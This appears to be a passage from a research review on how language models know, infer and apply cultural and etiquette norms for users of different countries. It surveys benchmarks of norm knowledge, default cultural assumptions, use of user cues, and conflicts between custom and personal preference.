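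When Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the local languages, the differences it described between societies grew to nearly the right size, but it got only slightly better at saying how the societies differ. Its compression doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. To examine this, the researchers asked each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When the models answered about each country in its own language, the added differences matched the survey more closely in two models but not in the other two.

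Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the cleanest test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain any difference between their ratings. On a scale where 1 means a model reproduced all of the surveyed difference, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so they reproduced essentially none of it. An agent that takes a message in Arabic as a sign of its principal's norms still has to find out which Arab country she is in, and even then these models could not have predicted what difference the country makes.

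### Applying a norm to a situation

An agent must apply norms as well as know them. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2024) presents models with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and asks whether a character behaved acceptably. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and, for stories that no local norm covers, "neutral". In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. If the party is in Egypt, the answer is "no", because guests there leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

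The stories leave out the country, and the prompt supplies one of three kinds of help:

- the country alone;
- the country and a broad value, such as appreciation for the host's effort;
- the rule itself, such as leaving a small amount of food.

When given the rule, the best models answered fewer than 82% of the questions correctly. Two graduate students who judged 480 of the stories with the same help got 95.6% right. When given only the country and a value, the best models scored below 60%, where random guessing would score 33%. People still scored above 90%, but on only 36 stories about India, China and South Korea, which is weak evidence about people in general.

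Models made errors even when they had the rule, so missing knowledge cannot explain those errors. Rao and colleagues found that models recognized acceptable behavior better than unacceptable or neutral behavior, and suspect that the models tend to agree. That tendency would be a problem in an agent whose principal asks, "This present is fine, isn't it?", and gift-giving is one of the benchmark's four subjects. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

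*CultureForest* (2026) tests more recent models in conditions closer to real use. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions and eight subjects, including business culture, greetings and religion. Each question is based on three norms from one country, for example that bargaining is acceptable in business meetings in Afghanistan. At least one of the three must be a norm that people there should not break.

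Each question comes in three versions. In the easy version, the model picks the one option out of four that respects all three norms. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. In the hard version, it gets no options and writes its own answer. A small model that the researchers trained for this purpose then checks whether the answer satisfies each norm, violates it or does neither.

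The hard score runs from −100, for a model that violates every norm, to 100, for one that satisfies every norm. A model whose answers were all noncommittal would score −50.

| Model | Easy (% correct) | Medium (% correct) | Hard (−100 to 100) | Hard: gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 | 79.8 |
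| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 50.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 96.0 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 89.5 |

Companies have since released newer models in all of these families. Stricter scoring accounts for part of the large drop in scores from the easy to the medium version. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 52% of the time. Still, the medium version is closer to the task of an agent considering a single present, because the agent has no other options to compare it with.

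Scores vary more between countries than between models. In the hard version, leading models scored 72 to 89 points higher on their best country than on their worst. The models also tended to do well or badly on the same countries, so switching to another company's model would seldom help a principal from a country that is badly served.

In the hard version, every leading model's answers violated norms in under 1% of judgments, but noncommittal answers were common. For norms that people should never break, GPT-5.2's answers satisfied 66.0% and were neutral on 33.5%, and the smallest models were neutral on more than half. Some neutral verdicts may be harmless, since a sensible short answer need not address all three norms. But a vague answer doesn't help an agent that has to decide whether to send the hamper.

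*CultureForest* also tried to separate knowing a norm from using it. It counted a norm as known if the model accepted a statement of it as true and rejected the opposite statement. Models did better in the medium version when they knew most of the norms behind a question, but GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models although it knew the smallest share of the norms. Every model improved when all three norms were in the prompt, but their ranking stayed the same and errors remained. Longer reasoning before the answer brought only small gains.

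These results show that a model can know a norm and still misjudge the case, which bears on the question Eriksson and colleagues left open but does not settle it. A true-or-false test shows whether a model recognizes a written rule, whereas the survey benchmark concerns how strongly people in a society feel about something, which is not written in any rule.

### Norms in conversation and on the web

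People seldom ask an AI whether a custom exists. More often they ask for something that a custom affects, such as a speech or a plan. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) sorts norms by where they apply, what they govern and how people enforce them, so that researchers can look for violations in ordinary conversations. Its most useful distinction is between norms among people, such as when to arrive at a party, and norms for the AI's own conduct toward its user. A chatbot could break the second kind, and offend a Canadian, by asking about her wealth uninvited.

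Researchers wrote 40 prompts for each norm in the etiquette collection of Rao and colleagues, varying what the user wanted, how the norm came into play and whether the prompt named the country. One language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another decided whether the reply violated them. For norms among people, a reply counted as a violation if it encouraged the user to break the norm.

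| Model | Norms among people, country not named | Norms among people, country named | AI's own conduct, country not named | AI's own conduct, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country clearly reduced the rate in only one case, Gemini 2 Flash on norms among people. All three models had lower rates for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China and South Korea. Cheng and colleagues rightly call the exercise a demonstration, because no human experts checked the verdicts and each figure comes from a single run in May and June 2025. All three models are also well out of date now.

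These rates are far higher than those in *CultureForest*, where violations stayed below 1% for the leading models. Both the models and the prompts differ. In some of the prompts by Cheng and colleagues, the user was already breaking a norm or nudged the AI to break one, and a model that tends to agree would go along. An agent's principal may also nudge it to break a norm without knowing it, for example by asking for a present that the recipient's customs rule out.

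The etiquette collection, *CultureForest* and *Cultural Compass* all take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organizations launched to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Community interviews and expert reviews support its entries, but an entry usually gives one rule for a whole country. A model that allowed for the many Egyptians who clear their plates would therefore lose points on these benchmarks. Any error in the Atlas also passes into all three benchmarks, so they cannot independently confirm one another. The survey of 90 societies is separate evidence, and it measures degrees of approval instead of fixed rules.

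In all of these tests the model only produces words. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (October 2024) presents *CASA*, a benchmark that tests agents on online shops and discussion forums. It varies both the user's request and what the agent finds on the page, so either can contain the cultural problem. Newer models have since replaced those available at the time, but the benchmark's shopping tasks come closest to the thank-you gift. The principal may ask for something that would offend the client, or the shop may return an unsuitable product for a harmless request. She can ignore bad advice in a conversation, but not if the agent has already placed the order.

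## What models assume without cues, and what they do with cues

Tests of what models know about norms usually name a country in the prompt, but a request such as "Send the client a thank-you gift today" does not. When a prompt named no society, four leading models judged everyday behavior much as they predicted Americans would, although those predictions were not especially accurate. When a conversation contains cues, models can usually infer which country the user comes from, but they often don't use that information in their answers.

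### Judgments without a named society

Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to rate the 150 scenarios of the Global Study again, this time without naming a society. They repeated each question five times and averaged the answers to get each model's unconditioned profile. They then measured how far this profile was, on average across the scenarios, from the profile the same model had produced for each of the 90 societies, in points on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

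| Model | Closest named society | Distance to that society | Distance to the model's average for all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia (United States second, at 0.17) | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches. The researchers tested whether the United States came first only because it lay near the middle of a model's estimates, where it would be close to almost anything. They ranked the 90 societies by how near each lay to the average of the others. The United States came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model, so a central position cannot explain the match.

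The models don't necessarily give American answers. Eriksson and colleagues also compared the ratings each model gave without cues with the ratings people in the 90 societies had given. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that Americans rate the acceptability of making a phone call in a restaurant at 0.6 on average and Italians rate it at 0.1. A model estimates 0.0 for Americans and also answers 0.0 when the prompt doesn't name a group. The model is relying on its estimate for Americans, but that estimate is wrong and is much closer to the Italian rating. Since the models generally rated behavior as less acceptable than respondents did, their estimates for Americans probably resemble the real norms of somewhat stricter societies.

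An American principal therefore cannot count on a model's default to serve them well. The lean toward the United States is also small. The profiles that models gave without a named society lay 0.19 to 0.30 points from the models' averages for all societies, about as far as the profile of a typical named society. When a prompt named a society, the models' estimates were off by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average, so removing the lean would correct only a small part of an agent's errors about a stranger.

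A model sometimes uses its default even when the prompt names a society. In 195 of about 83,000 calls, GPT-5 declined to estimate the named society's ratings. When these replies still included a number on the scale, it was an estimate for no particular society.

### Other signs of a default culture

A model's default may differ with the kind of task. *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the concepts of time, death, success, family and freedom. The study collected 20 metaphors per concept for each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and 20 with no country in the prompt. It then converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to test whether the metaphors without a country were closer to the American ones than to those of each of the other four countries.

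The metaphors without a country were reliably closer to the American ones in six of the 20 comparisons and to the other country's in two. The remaining 12 showed no reliable difference. The lean toward the United States was clearest for time and death, and there was none for family. The three results for success and freedom pointed in different directions and were the weakest statistically. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 20 comparisons. Chang and colleagues call the pattern "Western defaultism", but their data support the narrower claim that one model leans toward American imagery on some subjects.

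A default can also be present inside a model without appearing in its final answer. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *CulTrace*, trained decoders that translate a model's internal activations into sentences. They asked three small open models questions about ten countries and used the decoders to see which culture each layer, or successive stage of processing, seemed to represent. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the decoded text mentioned Japan in the early and middle layers and Korea in later ones. The final answer was a Korean pancake.

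Japan was the most common wrong culture in that model for all ten countries, including Spain and Ethiopia. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, it was the United States. Yu and colleagues call these model-specific default cultures. They also found that Llama's activations pointed to the right country in later layers for countries that are less represented in its training data. This was around layer 13 on average for China and the United States, and around layer 22 for Algeria.

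The questions named or implied a country, so these defaults are not an unconditioned profile. They suggest that a default can interfere even when a model has been told where the user is. However, the decoders are themselves language models, so some of the references to Japan may be a decoder's guesses when the activations carry little information. Larger models may also behave differently. Even so, a developer who wants to correct a model's default should measure it first, because it may not be American.

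### How a cue should change an answer

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether a good cue moves a model away from its default, as it should. In the paper's dataset, CAPRI, a user talks with a chatbot and then asks about a picture, for example, "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" Both 40 °C and 104 °F can be correct, so the better answer depends on the user. The researchers chose units of measurement because most countries have one standard for each quantity, so an answer can be right or wrong for a given user, which is seldom true of a norm.

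They describe the ideal answer with a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) · P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, y is a possible answer and B is a possible background, which in CAPRI means a country. P(B | X) is how likely each background is, given the conversation. P(y | X, B) is how likely the model is to give answer y to a user with that background. The model should multiply the two for each background and add up the results.

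Suppose the user mentions buying the thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer. The model assigns a 90% probability to the user being French and 10% to the user being American. It would always answer a French user in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit, so the probability of an answer in Celsius is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Without the mention of Fnac, the sum would have the same form, but P(B | X) would reflect what the model assumes about users in general.

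A model may not recognize that Fnac suggests France, or it may recognize this and still answer in Fahrenheit. CAPRI separates these failures by having the model do two things for each conversation, identify where the user is from and answer the user's question.

### Six levels of cue

Miao and colleagues wrote each conversation in versions for ten countries (or nine, where British usage is mixed) and at six levels of cues. The table shows the levels for a French user who needs help with a thermometer, and how often the models inferred the right country.

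| Level | What comes before the final question | Right country inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Nothing | Almost never |
| Neutral conversation | A conversation with wording that fits any country | Almost never |
| One cue | The conversation stops after the first cue, such as the name Antoine | About 80% |
| Two cues | The conversation stops after the second cue, such as a French phone number | Almost always |
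| Two cues, full conversation | The conversation continues to its natural end | Almost always |
| Stated background | The neutral conversation, plus "I am from France" | Always |

Other cues included newspapers, postal codes, date formats and the local mains voltage. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast and inexpensive model, and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the first tests, the models answered without reasoning beforehand.

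Without cues, the models chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time. With one cue, they named the right country in about 80% of conversations, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly and still lagged with both cues. The gap narrowed when the user stated a country, except in Llama. The prompt had told the models to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background, so they were not merely unaware that the user's country mattered. Some of the cues even contained a unit. In one conversation about the distance between two cats, a Chinese user first remarks that it feels like 25 °C.

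When people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years took the chatbot's role, they gave a suitable unit in 91% of cases. Some conversations contained American cues instead, to check that participants were reading them, and in those conversations they gave an American unit only 75% of the time. People may also fall back on habit when a cue calls for something else.

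### Reasoning in two steps

The models improved when they reasoned before answering, and improved most when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first and then answer accordingly. With these instructions, the best reasoning models in each family chose the right unit about as often as they had named the right country, or more often. The models already had both facts, that the user was French and that the French use Celsius, but had not combined them.

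Small models benefited less. The researchers counted how often a model's written reasoning explicitly based the choice of unit on the user's country. In the Gemma 4 family, this happened in 3% of cases for the smallest model, 37% for the next and 93% for the largest. For Qwen3-VL, it happened in 71% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 97% with 32 billion. The researchers counted by searching for particular phrases, and found that this missed some reasoning that made the link implicitly.

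A developer could easily add such an instruction to an agent's prompt. It should help most with currencies, clothing sizes and date formats, where the model has the information but doesn't use it. It should help less with norms. Longer reasoning brought only small gains in *CultureForest*, and an inference from "the user is Brazilian" to "Brazilians would find this acceptable" still depends on the model's weak estimate of Brazilian norms.

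### An American who uses Celsius

CAPRI also tested where models assume a user is from when there is no conversation. They most often declined to guess, and when they did name a country, it was usually the United States. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named the United States 94% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version refused to guess. Llama and Gemini also named Japan, the United Kingdom and India fairly often.

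Their choice of units did not fit this guess. Without cues, the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans seldom use for everyday measurements. If Qwen had followed the formula, its 94% guess would have led it to answer in Fahrenheit about 94% of the time. For prices, the models returned to American conventions, and Gemini answered in dollars every time. An agent's default is therefore better understood as a separate habit for each question than as the customs of one country.

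The frequency of words on the web explains only part of this. In a large collection of text the researchers searched, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined. Metric units made up about 60% of the mentions for distance and temperature, but imperial units made up about 70% for speed, and mentions of size were split about evenly.

A default can serve many people without reflecting any knowledge of them. A program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, by a rough calculation from the makeup of the dataset. This is better than the models did without cues, but it would give the wrong currency to everyone outside the United States.

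### Answers that change without becoming local

Questions about units have correct answers, but an agent must also interpret vaguer expressions. If a principal asks it to call the client "in the evening", it has to decide whether 6 p.m. counts. Miao and colleagues also asked models to describe a clock time with a word such as "afternoon" or "evening", and a quantity with a word such as "some" or "half". Since people in one country may disagree about these words, the researchers measured how often a model's answer differed between two countries when only the country changed in the conversation.

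The answers differed more as cues accumulated, but they did not always become more local. For ten pictures of clocks, one cue led Gemini to replace "evening" with "night" for nine of the ten countries.

A hint and an explicit statement can also have opposite effects. Gemini described the eggs in a basket as "some" in a neutral conversation. It switched to "half" when the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba, and returned to "some" when the user wrote "I am from Brazil". Miao and colleagues suggest that the model may associate the hints with Latin America in general. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent has adapted to the user. Developers need to check the change against what people in that country would say, and CAPRI has no such standard for these expressions.

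### The language of the prompt

Every written request gives a cue through its language. The CAPRI conversations were in English, which may itself suggest an English-speaking user. Miao and colleagues therefore translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to the larger Qwen model. The model then recognized the user's country easily, even without other cues, but here too it did not always use that knowledge. It answered in dollars 29% of the time without other cues and 5% of the time with both.

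The prompt's language can also affect the values a model expresses. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models' values were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between English and Chinese. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in both languages. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (putting more weight on ties to other people) and more holistic (paying more attention to context), while its answers in English were more independent and analytic. According to MIT Sloan, the team also found these differences in ERNIE, the Chinese company Baidu's model.

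*The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes how robust the result is. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compares models' answers with survey responses from the United States and China. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 moved toward American or Chinese responses depending on the prompt's language and whether it named a culture. GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to American responses, even when prompted in Chinese or told to answer as Chinese people would. A Chinese company makes DeepSeek, so a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict its default.

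When the language of a prompt changes a model's answer, the change may have little to do with the culture of that language's speakers. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) examines which feelings models rate as ideal. Psychologists expect people in East Asian cultures to value calm more and excitement less than Americans do. The models rated excited feelings higher in English than in Chinese (4.52 against 4.12), as expected, but they also rated calm feelings higher in English (4.93 against 4.72). English prompts seemed to make the ratings more intense in general.

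When Eriksson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, entirely in Turkish, about everyday norms in four countries, it described larger differences between the countries than it did in English, but these differences matched the survey less well.

Text in a language also reflects who publishes in it. In a Fortune article, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. She also cites a Nature study that found evidence of Chinese state media in models' training data. A user in Taipei or Singapore who writes in Chinese may share none of the views this material promotes.

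At least for pictures, naming a place may be a more reliable cue than changing the language. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tests text-to-image models and scores the values their images express. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese did not reliably change any score, but changing the place named in a Chinese prompt from the United States to China changed nine of 72. The result for taarof was the opposite, because writing in Persian helped most models much more than mentioning Iran did. One possible reason is that taarof is largely a matter of phrasing, which models learn from Persian conversations and which pictures don't have.

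An agent should therefore treat the language of a request as evidence about whom it serves, while recognizing that the language may also shift its answers for no good reason. If a Korean employee writes in English because her company requires it, her English is not evidence that she follows American norms. If the company's files show that she works in Seoul, the agent should rely on that instead.

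### Is inferring a background stereotyping?

Guessing a user's country from their name and then treating them as a typical citizen of that country is close to stereotyping. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalization can perpetuate stereotypes, ignore the situation of people with two cultures and misread what a user wants. They cite *Stereotype or Personalization?* by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), which concerns how a user's identity biases chatbots' recommendations.

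Naming a culture can narrow a model's answers, as the metaphor study shows. Chang and colleagues told Gemini to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes, but when they asked for Indian metaphors about death, 17 of the 20 compared it to a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Prompts that didn't name a country often produced more variety. Both images are authentic, and either would be reasonable as a single answer, but a model that gives nearly every Indian user the same image doesn't reflect the differences among more than a billion people.

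Guessing a user's values from her name would also often be inaccurate, because a name is uncertain evidence of a country, and a country is often poor evidence of a person's values or tastes. Most of the variation in work-related values lies within countries, so an agent that inferred a user's values from her nationality would often be wrong even if it had guessed the nationality correctly. Immigrants and their children would be misjudged most often, because they are the most likely to have a name that suggests one country and a life that fits another. CAPRI cannot show how models treat them, because both cues in each conversation point to the same country. For example, it doesn't include a user called Mei with a London postcode.

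The main reply is that an agent that ignores cues still makes an assumption. Leaving the evidence about the user out of the formula does not remove P(B | X), so the model's built-in assumption stays in place. In CAPRI's no-cue results, models that declined to guess the user's country still had to quote prices in some currency, and they mostly chose dollars. Under a policy of never inferring anyone's background, an agent would quote prices to a user in Seoul as if she were American.

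This reply is convincing where an agent has to choose something and most people in a country do the same thing, as with currencies and units, but it is much weaker for tastes and values. If a French sender asks for a thank-you gift for a client, her address is a good reason to show the price in euros but a poor reason to choose wine. She loses little if the agent ignores her address when choosing the gift, because it can use what it knows about the client or show her a few options.

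An agent often doesn't need to guess a user's nationality. It can quote a price in the currency of the company's account, regardless of the user's name, and check her earlier letters to a client to see whether she uses his first name. When the agent does have to guess, it can state its assumption along with the answer, for example by writing that the price is in euros because the delivery address is in Lyon. The user can then correct a wrong guess in a few words.

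## Whose norms apply when the person, the employer and the place disagree

An agent that has worked out where its principal comes from must still decide how much weight to give that, because most actions also affect other people, whose norms may differ. In tests, some language models nearly always recommend the local custom when norms conflict, while others often let one person's preference override it. Models also tend to abandon what they know about a country's customs when the prompt contradicts it.

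### Four parties to one email

Suppose a purchasing manager in Leeds types to her agent, "Tell the supplier the last batch was bad and we won't pay until he replaces it." The supplier runs a workshop in Thailand. The norms of four parties could bear on this email:

- The principal is the buyer, who writes bluntly to everyone.
- Her organization has bought from the workshop for years and wants to go on doing so. Only its legal department may threaten to withhold payment.
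- The recipient is the supplier, who expects people to raise problems indirectly.
- The place is Thailand, where, according to the Cultural Atlas, people generally avoid criticizing others directly.

The recipient's norms usually match those of the place, but the supplier could move to Leeds and keep his expectations. Place matters most when other people are watching. If the buyer complains by email, only the supplier reads it, but a complaint on the workshop floor would embarrass him in front of his staff.

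*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) names two opposite errors. An agent over-culturalizes when it enforces a culture's norms on someone who departs from them, for example by sending a delicately worded email to a supplier who has asked the buyer for years to be frank. It over-personalizes when it serves its principal but offends the recipient, for example by passing on her words to a man who takes them as an insult.

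Assistants that remember their users are especially at risk of the second error. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests for it by giving a model a list of a user's preferences and asking it to write a complete message to someone else. One version of the prompt also tells the model to suppress any preference that would violate the norms of the task. A note in an agent's memory that the buyer "likes short, blunt answers" describes how she wants the agent to write to her, and is weak evidence of how she wants to address a supplier.

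*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the model mark each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" before it writes. The model should suppress a preference that is irrelevant or inappropriate, or that conflicts with the norms of the context or the user's intent. This rule is sensible for old notes in memory, but an agent would go too far if it also used it to override an instruction the buyer gave for this particular email.

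### Custom against preference

Borah and her co-authors built a test called PACT that makes models choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference. Each item describes a situation with two people, an actor and a receiver, and the custom comes from the receiver's country. Each person favors either the custom or a personal alternative.

The situations come from the etiquette stories of Rao and colleagues and from a collection of customs drawn from Wikipedia. For each custom, GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with it. For example, at an Indian dinner where guests wait for the host, the actor would like to start while the food is hot. The researchers varied the actor's country (the same as the receiver's, a nearby one or a distant one) and the age and gender of both people, which turned 6,640 situations into 318,720 items.

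They used three configurations and left out the case where both people favor the custom, because it has no conflict. The table shows how often models allowed the preference.

| Who wants to depart from the custom | Llama 3.1 (8B), etiquette stories | DeepSeek (7B), Wikipedia customs | Average of larger open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actor | 35.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Only the receiver | 37.2% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
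| Both | 75.0% | 61.0% | 26.2% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the larger models recommended the custom about three times in four even though neither person wanted it. This is not always a mistake, because a custom may protect people who are not in the item. A couple in China may prefer to plan their wedding privately, but their parents have an interest in it too. The recommendation is harder to defend when the custom affects only the two people in the conversation, as an indirect style of email usually does.

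The models differed greatly. Mistral allowed the preference in fewer than 1% of cases. Qwen allowed it in 8% or 13% and DeepSeek in 2% or 24%, depending on which collection the situation came from. Llama (45% and 34%) and GPT-5.4-mini (28%) were more permissive. Rates for the same model also vary between the researchers' analyses, and Llama's reaches 74% in one of them, so the order of the models is more reliable than any single figure. In items about a dinner in Korea where the group is smoking, Mistral always chose to accept a cigarette, while Qwen always chose to decline politely.

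Some of these differences arise late in a model's development, during the training that teaches it to follow instructions. The researchers found that this training moved Llama and Qwen toward allowing preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral toward the custom. A firm that switches to another company's model may therefore unintentionally change how its agent treats suppliers.

Country shifted the models' choices by an average of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender, according to the project page by Borah and colleagues. In one analysis, the share of preferences allowed ranged from 2.7% for the strictest country to 35.2% for the most lenient. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least permissive about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Models also applied a country's customs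 more strictly to its own people than to foreigners.

So a Pakistani who wants an exception at home would get less support from these models than an Australian would. The models may reflect real differences in strictness, but they may also repeat reputations, and a country's reputation for tightness is a poor guide to how strictly its people judge particular behaviors.

The reason for a preference made a modest difference. Models allowed 29.9% of preferences about taste, style or identity and 25.7% of those about health, diet or safety, compared with 22.5% for convenience and 18.5% for comfort and habit. They allowed 25.1% of preferences about directness, like the buyer's. But when Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by how much was at stake, there was almost no difference: models allowed 23.5% of the high-stakes preferences and 24.4% of the low-stakes ones.

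PACT leaves out much of the buyer's problem. Its scenarios have no employer and always take place in the receiver's country. The model has to pick one side, although a real adviser would often suggest a compromise. Most of the results come from small models with four to eight billion parameters, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Telling the models to balance culture and preference mostly changed how often they chose each side by about one percentage point, so a developer cannot rely on such an instruction to correct the lean.

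### People disagree most about their own country

Neither choice in PACT is simply correct, so the researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations from a set of 63. Participants said what they would do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Agreement is the share who picked the more common answer, so it cannot fall below 50%.

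| Where the situation takes place | Would follow the custom themselves | Think following it is appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about the country they knew best. Borah and her co-authors suggest that norms look negotiable to people who are familiar with them. The survey's instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants which option followed the local custom. Someone who had never been to Nepal had little other information, so part of the agreement about foreign countries may show only that people accepted what they were told. The groups were also small. Many of the published examples have rates such as 80% or 83.3%, which suggests five or six people per group.

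The finding still matters for an agent trying to respect the supplier's culture, because if Thais disagree about Thai customs as much as these participants did about their own, around one in five would not give the typical answer.

What people would do also differed from what they thought others would accept. Brazilians would depart from the custom in 42.1% of cases but thought that others would accept this in only 30.0%. The reverse was true of South Africans, who would depart from it in 33.9% of cases but thought that others would accept this in 41.1%. An agent that copied the buyer's own conduct could misjudge what she considers acceptable from someone acting in her name.

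Models often gave the majority's answer, but their answers did not reflect how much people disagreed. The researchers had each model answer repeatedly while posing as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether its answers varied more on the situations that divided people. The highest correlation between a model's variation and human disagreement was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. An agent's consistent answers are therefore little evidence that people agree.

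In several everyday cases the models were stricter than people. Four in five participants would arrive at a dinner in Singapore without a gift if they preferred to, but the models chose this 20% of the time on average. At least 83% of participants would rather wait their turn when a friend at a Brazilian market waves them to the front of the queue, but the models rarely chose this.

### When the prompt states a false custom

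A principal may also misstate the local norm to the agent. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do. The documented custom is to put it aside and open it later. The paper's "contradictory norm" is that people open gifts immediately.

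Three open models received the country alone, the country with the true norm, or the country with the contradictory norm. Two other models then judged whether the advice matched the documented custom.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Qwen 3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

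The false statement lowered the share of matching answers by 32 to 47 percentage points. When the prompt named only the country, Llama advised that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite, but it advised the opposite when the prompt called this impolite. It also made up reasons for false customs, for example that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

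The models still held the correct information. Arif and his co-authors took scenarios that a model had answered correctly from the country alone, and blocked its access to the false statement while it generated the answer. Llama's share of matching answers rose from 25.5% to 88.9%, and Gemma's from 17.6% to 85.7%. Both models accepted false norms more often when the prompt named a country, perhaps because the country made the claim sound like a fact about a real place.

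The framing of the false norm had a large effect on how often the advice still matched the documented custom. The table shows the match rates when the researchers changed only the framing.

| Framing of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Introduced with "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
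| Followed by the user's doubt that it is right | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

An agent that looks up Thai business etiquette on the web is in the same situation as the models in the top row, where all three nearly always accepted the false norm. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain from that norm, but in business someone might. If the supplier wrote back that buyers in Thailand always pay before they complain, a model like these could believe it and advise the buyer to pay first.

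The models in CultureLens are mid-sized at most, and the researchers note that larger ones may accept false norms less often. CultureLens also takes its true norms from the Cultural Atlas, so, like the earlier etiquette benchmarks, it allows only one rule per country.

### When to take someone's word

Training a model to resist every claim that conflicts with its knowledge would be a poor remedy. When the same researchers trained the models on examples that corrected false norms, the share of answers matching the documented custom rose to between 85% and 93%. But the models became much less likely to accommodate one person's unusual request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Llama recommended the considerate response, which is to honor the request, in 74.9% of cases before the training and 25.6% afterwards. The rates for Gemma and Qwen fell by similar amounts.

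Adding examples of genuine requests to the training raised Llama's figure to 100%, and nearly all of these answers also mentioned that the usual custom is different. However, Llama became slightly less resistant to false norms when the prompt named a country, and the loss was larger when it did not. The requests were all sincere and similar in form, so the result does not show that a model could recognize a false claim worded as a request.

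The experiment suggests that an agent should treat what people say about their own wishes as close to conclusive, and what they say about someone else's as less certain. If the supplier writes, "Please just tell me what is wrong," the agent should be direct with him, whatever the Cultural Atlas says about Thailand. If the buyer, who has dealt with him for years, says, "He prefers it straight," the agent should believe her unless his emails suggest otherwise. The two people's correspondence is better evidence than the customs of either country, much as contract law gives the parties' past dealings more weight than trade usage.

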